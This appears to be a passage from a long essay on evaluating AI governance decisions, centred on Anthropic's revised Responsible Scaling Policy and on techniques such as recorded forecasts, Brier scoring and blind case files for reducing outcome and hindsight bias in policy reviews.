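The tests were not accurate enough to show how high the risk was. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, though passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

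Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. But Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and later led the work on Anthropic's new policy, now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that a single threshold could do this. Companies would have to reach it early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough for the evidence to convince the world.

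Governments also did less than Anthropic had hoped. It had expected that some safeguards for the most capable models would be too difficult for any single company to implement alone, and that governments would by then see the danger and help. Instead, American policy shifted its focus to competitiveness and economic growth.

### Did the mechanism work before the change?

Karnofsky believes that the policy made Anthropic's models harder to misuse for weapons. This took cooperation across many departments. Engineers had to build the classifiers into products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and partners selling the models had to run the same checks. The published goal gave them all a reason to prioritize the work. This account is useful process-tracing evidence because it describes how the policy changed decisions inside the company. But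 it comes from someone who was responsible for the policy, and he is unsure that the result justified the effort.

The effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures against model theft, such as limiting how fast data could leave its network. Karnofsky worries that it neglected ordinary security as a result. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against skilled insiders.

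The mechanism largely stopped working when the next goal looked impossible. People understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against state-backed hackers, and RAND had described the strongest level of security as "currently not possible". According to Karnofsky, staff felt they could either try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since this would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Let p be the chance that the model has really reached the threshold, L what the company would lose by wrongly denying it, and C the cost of declaring it. A company that considers only its own costs will declare the threshold reached when

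p × L > C

Suppose L is 150 and a pause costs 100. The company will then admit the danger only if p is above 67%. If it has to publish a report costing 10 instead, it will admit the danger when p is above about 7%. When tests are ambiguous, the company will therefore be far more candid under the weaker rule, but admitting the danger will commit it to much less. Karnofsky felt this pressure while working on the policy, though he does not think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

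### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models.

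METR had described the problem of reckless competitors in 2023, so it can't be the main thing that Anthropic learned. The company's stated reasons are ambiguous tests, the political climate and the difficulty of the higher requirements. Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the original design, and says that the poor prospects for regulation were already known. A design flaw counts against the original decision, whereas a change in the political climate may be bad luck.

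Williams and Freund compare Anthropic's options. It could have kept the promise and fallen behind if it had to pause, or kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. They prefer what Anthropic did, which was to drop the promise openly and publish more information. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that other companies may use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

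There is little evidence yet on whether public goals can replace a binding rule. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company met one goal, an internal method for finding ways around its weapons classifiers, almost three months early. Anthropic itself chose the goal and judged the result, and it had been moderately confident of success. A better test will be how it treats a goal that would delay a profitable model.

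By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and version 3.4 has a new threshold for AI that automates AI research. The earlier threshold was the ability to fit two years of past progress into one. A model meets the new threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of progress. Reviewers can check whether such a change is a clarification or an evasion by asking whether any existing model would have met the old definition but not the new one.

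### What the critics got right

Some people objected to RSPs from the start. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), an index of forum posts, includes both *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* and *RSPs are pauses done right*. Opponents argued that a company that can rewrite its policy has not committed to anything, and that campaigners should ask governments to limit AI development directly. One opponent opened a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause. By the spring of 2026, the market probability was near zero.

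That critic left a public record, but others are harder to credit. After version 3.0 appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, reminded readers that he had called the policy empty. One person searched for a published prediction and could not find one, but another remembered him making such predictions to a group of more than 30 people in 2024. Those who were there have good reason to trust his judgement more, but everyone else has only that person's recollection. The lone-critic trap also applies, so his reasons matter more than his conclusion.

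| What went wrong | Who foresaw it in 2023 | Did it depend on governments? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous | METR and Anthropic warned that the science was immature, but no one seems to have predicted such long ambiguity | No |
| Competitors adopted weaker policies | METR feared that reckless companies would rush ahead | Partly, since regulation could have bound them all |
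| One company could not provide the strongest safeguards | Anthropic said some levels might need research breakthroughs; Karnofsky already doubted that security against states was achievable in time | Partly, since such security needs government help |
| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Critics, because the company could change its own rules | Partly, since a law would have removed the choice |
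| Lawmakers required publication but not pauses | METR said that voluntary policies would not be enough, but hoped that regulation would follow | Entirely |

The third row is the strongest evidence against the original design. Karnofsky had doubted that companies could protect their models against states if powerful AI came soon, but he expected them to push back against unachievable requirements or work something out later. The design therefore included a requirement that one of its main supporters thought might be impossible, which was a fault regardless of what governments did.

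### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Whether Anthropic broke a promise is a separate question from whether the promise was wise. Someone can be right to abandon a bad promise and still owe something to the people who relied on it.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it always reserved the right to revise the policy, that its board approved the change, and that no situation requiring a pause had arisen. But in 2023 the company said it expected most updates to be incremental, and removing the central rule was not. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) also described the whole policy as "a public commitment". Williams and Freund add that many people seem to have thought the promise was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for that impression.

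Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to act on it. That is better than secretly breaking it, but it gives outsiders good reason to discount the company's other voluntary commitments and those of its competitors.

On 18 November 2026, Max Tegmark, who chairs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, and other prominent figures issued a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed, including safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

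The February decision is only modest evidence for this claim, because a careful company convinced by the argument about competitors might have made the same decision. The accusation of racing matters more, and whether it is true depends on how fast Anthropic is moving and with what safeguards. Both charges concern the company's conduct, so even if they are right, a stricter policy enforced by a regulator might still work.

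The same week, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before its planned stock market listing. This slightly supports the argument that the new rules make it easier for the company to be candid, since it had financial reasons to keep quiet.

Williams and Freund argued more specifically that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June the company called for government authority to block risky models. *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026) describes a draft proposal to Congress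 that would allow blocking if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These thresholds are lower than those in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which was about catastrophes with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also plans to propose policies on the speed of AI research. These steps answer part of the criticism, but they do not show that Anthropic was pushing hard enough when it dropped its promise.

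### What companies would have done without RSPs

Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. That claim rests on a before-and-after comparison, but METR was already consulting several parties about the idea, and the British government was urging companies to adopt such policies. Without Anthropic's example, other developers might have published something similar, perhaps later or in vaguer terms.

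The ASL-2 safeguards probably changed little, since Anthropic said they overlapped substantially with its July 2023 commitments to the White House. The ASL-3 safeguards are the most likely to have had a real effect. Some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons, though they may have been responding to the same danger rather than to Anthropic.

Critics think safety researchers could have built support for direct limits on AI development if they had spent less effort on tests and company policies. Karnofsky replies that he has seen almost no political appetite for such limits, and he thinks recent events set back campaigns for an immediate pause more than they set back RSPs. Both sides are interpreting the same government inaction, so a reviewer choosing between them would need evidence about whether RSPs weakened support for stricter laws, such as legislators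 dropping a proposal because companies already had policies.

The idea never had a full trial as METR proposed it, because few companies adopted strict policies and the tests were not good enough. Much of this was foreseeable, so it still counts against the idea. The idea seems to have worked at Anthropic in a narrower role, which was to make a company build difficult but achievable safeguards. There is much less evidence about other companies. Adopting a policy in 2023 was a reasonable experiment, since the alternative was mostly vaguer commitments. Anthropic's mistake was to present an experiment as a commitment, with requirements that it might be unable to meet alone.

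### When a failed plan shows naivety

RSPs were also part of a larger plan. In April 2026, *Have we already lost?* described what its author believed was the AI safety community's strategy in mid-2024. The community would buy time, mainly through conditional company commitments, then use moderately powerful AI to help with safety research, and turn the results into technical and policy solutions. The community therefore invested heavily in Anthropic, in tests of dangerous abilities and in practical methods for controlling current models. One reader objected that this was one group's plan, not the whole field's.

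The author says that the community largely carried out the plan, so poor implementation can't explain all of its failures. Many of the governance plans failed, and the author thinks this reflects poorly on their own "naivete in 2024". That conclusion is justified only if the author was more confident than the evidence at the time supported. Suppose someone had given the plan a 30% chance of success and every alternative 10%. Failure would have been the most likely result, but choosing the plan would still have been right. If they had given it an 80% chance, its failure would be a reason to doubt their judgement, because a plan with a 30% chance of success is 3.5 times as likely to fail as one with an 80% chance. A forecast written down in 2024 would show how confident the author was.

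How fair the author's charge of naivety is depends on the reason for the failure. It is fairest for company commitments, because the pressure to weaken them was visible from the start and METR had written about it. It is weaker for the American election of November 2024, which brought in an administration hostile to much AI safety policy. Nobody in mid-2024 could have known the result, though a careful planner would have prepared for either outcome. Faster AI progress falls in between. *Have we already lost?* says people in 2024 sensed that progress was fast but did not know how fast, so the mistake would have been to rely on a plan that needed slow progress.

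Some things went better than the author had expected. *Have we already lost?* notes that many people in 2024 doubted that Anthropic could keep up with richer competitors, but by 2026 it could. Practical methods for aligning and controlling models also kept working at higher levels of ability than some had expected. If the author was naive in 2024 for not foreseeing the bad surprises, then by the same standard others were too gloomy for not foreseeing these. Counting only the failures would make almost any plan made under that much uncertainty look naive.

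## Organise the review so that outcome knowledge does less harm

Most reviews of adopted ideas begin after something has gone wrong, when reviewers already know the result and nobody has a record of what people expected. Changing what people write down beforehand, which cases they review, and what they know when they rate a decision helps more than relying on good intentions. Aiyer and colleagues found outcome bias even among people who said outcomes should not count.

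### Write the forecast down first

Before a policy starts, the people adopting it should record its aims, the result that would count as success, the review date, and the probability of success with and without the policy. A written forecast is more reliable than a remembered one. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people stated their expectations, learned an outcome, and then remembered their expectations as closer to that outcome than they had been. The same people did not show the usual bias when they rated how foreseeable the outcome had been, so hindsight does not distort every judgement.

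The Brier score grades a written probability by squaring the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a law requires AI companies to report accidents. An official gives a 0.7 probability that within two years the regulator will use these reports to warn other companies, and a critic gives 0.4. If no warning follows, the official scores 0.7² = 0.49 and the critic 0.4² = 0.16. If the regulator does issue a warning, the official scores 0.09 and the critic 0.36.

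One such score is weak evidence that the critic's forecast was better. If the official's 0.7 was right, the critic would score better three times in ten. The critic gave the missing warning a probability of 0.6 and the official gave it 0.3, so someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should now be 67% sure that the critic's was better. After 20 unrelated questions like this, the critic would be ahead only about one time in 20 if the official's probabilities were right.

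Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, shows how a dated record lets readers score forecasts later. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by December 2027. AI did so in September 2026, which gives Todd a Brier score of 0.86. Someone who had said 50% would have had a better score, 0.25. In August 2025 Todd had also forecast that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Todd made five formal forecasts for a forecasting panel, and three of the results fell within the stated ranges while two were far above them.

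Those two misses, on FrontierMath and a programming benchmark, should not count as separate errors. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that many of the forecasts fell halfway between the faster and slower trends.

The choice of questions also affects the verdict. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters underestimated a hacking benchmark by 20 points but did fairly well on the others. Todd looks at a longer period and more kinds of progress and concludes that almost everyone expected slower progress than occurred. A reviewer who chose between these sets of questions after seeing the results could make the same community look good or bad at forecasting.

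Scoring rules leave similar room for choice. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. Both figures are fair, but an organisation should decide how to count partial hits before it sees the results.

A forecast of what will happen under a policy is of limited use without one for the alternative. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains why such conditional forecasts can mislead. If forecasters expect a weaker economy when one party wins an election, this may be because a weak economy helps that party win. Similarly, forecasters may expect a rival country to be closer behind if a government restricts its access to chips, because governments tend to restrict rivals that are catching up. Officials can reduce the problem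 by asking for both forecasts just before the decision and telling forecasters to hold everything else fixed.

AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, so officials can get an outside forecast cheaply on the day they decide. Alexander reports that a test about a year earlier found AI much worse on conditional questions, and that experts still think it trails the best human forecasters on them. AI and human forecasters have also kept underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Even forecasts that turn out to be wrong are useful in a review as a record of what a well-informed outsider expected.

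### Choose cases by a fixed rule

As Baron and Hershey observed, inquiries mostly follow failures. Suppose a government has adopted 100 AI governance ideas, 60 sound and 40 unsound, and that 30% of the sound ideas and 50% of the unsound ones turn out badly. That makes 38 failures, from 18 sound ideas and 20 unsound ones. A commission that reviews only the failures will find that 53% of the ideas it examines were unsound, although only 40% of all the adopted ideas were. It will also miss the 20 unsound ideas that turned out well, and the government may repeat them.

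A random draw of 20 cases from the full list would include about eight unsound ideas, four of which had turned out well. If the commission wants to study failures closely, it can draw ten cases from the 38 failures and ten from the 62 successes, then weight its findings by the size of each group. The list has to cover everything adopted in a given period, including rules that lapsed and company policies that nobody has mentioned since. The commission should set the period and the selection method before looking up results.

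### Rate the decision before and after learning the outcome

Reviewers should first rate a decision from a dated case file that ends on the day of the decision. They should then learn what happened, rate the decision again, and publish both ratings. The first rating cannot contain outcome bias if the reviewers do not know the outcome. The second can take account of what the outcome reveals about hidden information. If a panel's average falls by three steps on a seven-step scale, the reviewers have to explain what they learned from the outcome that was not in the file.

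The person who assembles the file usually knows the outcome and may pick the memos that seem to have predicted it. One solution is to have a supporter and a critic of the policy each choose half of the documents.

Kneer and Skoczeń tested several ways of reducing the effect of outcomes. In one story, a strawberry farmer whose workers live beside a river spends the flood protection budget on their kitchens. Either the river stays low all season, or a flood kills a worker and two children. In another, a man testing a repaired car speeds through an intersection and either meets nobody or injures another driver. The table gives the gap in blame and deserved punishment between the good and bad endings, as Cohen's d.

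| Technique | Blame, flood | Blame, car | Punishment, flood | Punishment, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| Estimate the probability of harm before learning the outcome | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Read both cases side by side | 0.49 | Below 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Read both possible endings, then learn which happened | 0.48 | No clear gap | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Learn the earlier probability from an expert | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.12 |

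The flood figures for reading both endings come from an experiment with its own comparison group. Without the technique, the gaps in that group were 0.94 for blame and 1.22 for punishment.

Estimating the probability first helped little. In the flood story the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance, and in the car story the gap in blame grew. But participants wrote down only a probability before learning the outcome, and judged the person's conduct afterwards. Since none of them rated the decision beforehand, the main argument for two ratings is that reviewers cannot revise a rating they have already submitted.

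An expert's probability estimate worked best at removing the bias in judged probability. When an expert witness said that the chance of a flood had been 5%, people who were told different outcomes gave nearly the same probability (d = 0.10). More than half of them still put it above 5%, so the estimate should be displayed prominently to reviewers. In a real review, the expert has to make the estimate before the outcome, because an expert who makes it later is also open to hindsight bias. This is a strong reason to record forecasts at the start.

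Reviewers can also write down reasons why the opposite outcome could have happened. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of such methods, gives two possible reasons this works. People may split the difference between the two outcomes, or they may feel less certain and choose a middle answer. Either would soften a harsh verdict, whether or not the verdict was deserved. The technique is therefore better suited to estimating probabilities than to deciding whether an official was negligent.

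Comparing similar decisions that ended differently helped in both of Kneer and Skoczeń's stories, but Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found the reverse in *Overcoming the outcome bias*. Some participants judged two people together, one who meant to be fair but caused a bad result and one who was selfish but caused a good one. They gave more weight to outcomes than participants who judged only one of the two. Drawing attention to intentions before revealing the outcomes helped. One co-author, Francesca Gino, has faced questions about data in other papers, but the other three say on the website Many Co-Authors that Gino did not collect the data for this one.

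The two results are compatible because Kneer and Skoczeń's pairs were identical except for the outcome, so people could see that only luck differed. Sezer and colleagues' pairs also differed in intention, which is harder to compare than an outcome. Real policies are never identical, so reviewers should compare the case files and agree on how the decisions differed before they look at the outcomes.

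### What juries show about warnings

Legal researchers have studied whether a warning can replace hiding the outcome. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this in the experiment about the city's unwatched drawbridge by instructing some of the people who knew about the flood not to use hindsight. According to Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, the instruction made no significant difference. The city was held liable by 57.7% of people without the instruction and 56% of those with it.

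Professional training does not seem to solve the problem. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* quotes a study in which judges who knew about a harm thought they would have foreseen it, and could not correct for this when judging negligence.

Warnings about hindsight bias may work better if people receive them before the evidence. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2023) reports promising results from instructing jurors before the trial. According to JD Supra's *Pre-Instruct Your Jurors on Hindsight*, this early warning significantly reduced the bias. This is one study against several disappointing ones, but a warning takes little time to read, so a review panel may as well read one before opening the file. A panel reviewing a little-known AI rule can also hide the outcome, which courts can seldom do because there would be no trial if nobody had suffered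 harm.

### When everyone knows the outcome

Reviewers of the chip controls or GPT-2 will have read about what followed. Organisers could disguise the case by changing the names, dates and technology. For example, the GPT-2 case could become one about a chemistry laboratory deciding whether to publish a method that others could copy for about $50,000. But a disguise can remove facts that mattered, such as how hard it would be for China to replace foreign chipmaking tools. After the reviewers rate the case, the organisers should ask them to guess what it was and set aside the ratings of anyone who guessed correctly.

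Another option is to use reviewers from outside the field. An insurance regulator or a hydrologist may never have heard of responsible scaling policies, but can still judge whether a plan listed its options, estimated the odds and had a way of changing course. Outside reviewers will be worse at judging the strength of the technical evidence, but they can send written questions to a specialist, who answers only from documents that existed at the time.

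A language model whose training data end before the outcome might seem an ideal reviewer. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to this by having models predict whether an AI policy will pass, whom it will affect, and whether it will help or harm them, using only records from before the decision. The main tests use 679 human-labelled cases, and the researchers train models on earlier cases and test them on later ones. Their running example is the October 2022 chip controls.

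Le and colleagues warn that removing later events from the file does not remove what a model learned in training. A model trained on thousands of articles about DeepSeek may be influenced by them when it rates the 2022 rule, even if it doesn't mention them. Organisers can test for this by asking the model about the outcome without showing it the file, but a model that fails to answer may still have learned about the outcome in training.

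Their study also tests predictions, so it does not show that a model can judge whether a decision was good. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) report in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that commercial models' ratings of AI legislation vary with the prompt and the model. A model that knew nothing after February 2019 would be about as capable as GPT-2, unless someone trained a new model only on old text. For now, a panel could use models to look for missing options in a case file, but should not count their ratings as votes.

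### Does judging the process excuse failure?

The main objection to this approach is that people judged on their reasoning will learn to produce good paperwork. An agency could commission forecasts, list options, hold consultations, and then do what it had always intended. If the policy failed, reviewers might take those records as evidence that the agency had decided carefully.

Research gives the objection some support. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports on a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 people and up to 137 questions on world politics. Everyone received the same training, but some people were told they would be judged only on accuracy, others on how they reached their forecasts, and a third group on both equally. The accuracy group did best. Its averaged forecasts scored 0.277 on a version of the Brier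 scale that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better, compared with 0.297 for the mixed group and 0.330 for the process group.

Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and adding links to the written reasons, which is close to rewarding paperwork. The other half came from fellow forecasters' ratings of how useful the reasons were. Process accountability did have one advantage, which was that people who read reasons written under it improved their own forecasts more. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one version of each system.

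Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments, including this one, and found no overall difference between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability did better on complex tasks (d = 0.48) and process accountability on simple ones (d = 0.96). These averages deserve little weight because the results varied enormously between experiments and only three of the nine involved simple tasks. One entry in their list also has exactly the same numbers of participants as the forecasting tournament, which looks like a copying error.

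AI policy is a complex task, which seems to favour judging by outcomes. But the forecasters learned how a question had turned out about three times a month, while an official may wait five years for one ambiguous result. Outcomes are a good guide to performance when there are many of them and they arrive quickly. A fair rule can use both standards:

1. Reviewers grade the original decision from the case file. A document earns credit only if it could have changed the decision, for example a test result that would have stopped the release.
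2. The organisation scores every dated forecast behind its policies. People whose forecasts keep scoring badly lose influence over later decisions, however tidy their files are.
3. After a bad outcome, reviewers search for warnings missing from the file. They search equally hard in a similar case that turned out well, so that they can tell whether a fault was unusual.
4. Good process never decides whether to keep a policy. If the policy does not work, the organisation changes it, even if adopting it was sensible.

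With this rule, the agency with the excellent file can still lose its policy and its reputation for forecasting.

### Who should review

The people who proposed an idea know most about what they considered and have the most to lose, but they can still review themselves honestly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared a well-known scenario about AI progress, which they had co-written, with what happened. They reported that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. Another way of averaging the same data gave 75% to 84%, which would have made their predictions look better, and they explained why they thought that method was worse. Outsiders could check this because the predictions were public and specific. Without such a record, authors should supply documents and correct factual errors,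 but not rate their own decisions.

Funders want to show that they spent money well, and they can influence a review by choosing the cases or the reviewers. They can pay for a review and leave both choices to someone else. Rivals will look hardest for faults and sometimes find ones that friendly reviewers miss. But they also gain if a failure looks inexcusable. A panel with one supporter and one opponent is useful if both must agree on the standards beforehand.

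People's politics also affect whether they judge by outcomes or by process. Tetlock, Vieider and colleagues (2013) found that conservative managers preferred to judge people by outcomes and liberal managers by process. The difference grew when the subject was efficiency in public schools, and reversed when it was affirmative action. The same person may therefore judge export controls by outcomes and company safety policies by process, or the other way round.

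In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe how critics blame intelligence agencies for missing a threat, then for raising a false alarm, and how each round of blame produces symbolic reforms. Tetlock and Mellers recommend that opposing political camps agree in advance on measures of accuracy. AI agencies face the same two accusations and could settle on such measures before anyone knows which side the results will favour.

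### The report

A review that ends in a single grade hides disagreements between its parts. Carvão and colleagues avoid this by scoring AI proposals separately on goals such as national security and civil rights, without an overall verdict. A one-page report on an adopted idea can do the same for the four questions about the bet, its effect, its value and its execution. It should begin with these details:

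- **Idea:** the version, the date of the decision, and the alternative that reviewers compared it with.
- **Selection:** the rule that led to this case.
- **Reviewers:** their interests, and what they knew about the outcome.
- **Ratings:** the panel's average before and after learning the outcome, with the reason for any change.

The answers below use OpenAI's February 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2 as an example. They include rough confidence figures, which give the chance that an answer would stay the same if reviewers could read all of OpenAI's internal documents.

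| Question | Answer | Confidence | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it a sound bet at the time? | Yes, narrowly: OpenAI could end the delay but could not recall the model | 70% | Private forecasts from early 2019 that put the risk of misuse near zero |
| Did it have the intended effect? | Probably little effect on misuse | 75% | Evidence that capable abusers gave up for lack of the full model |
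| Was the effect worth its cost? | Unclear, leaning towards no, unless other developers learned a great deal from it | 55% | An estimate of the research and products that the delay prevented |
| Did the people responsible carry it out as proposed? | Yes: OpenAI withheld the model and reviewed its decision within six months, as promised | 90% | Proof that it gave the full model to others without safeguards |
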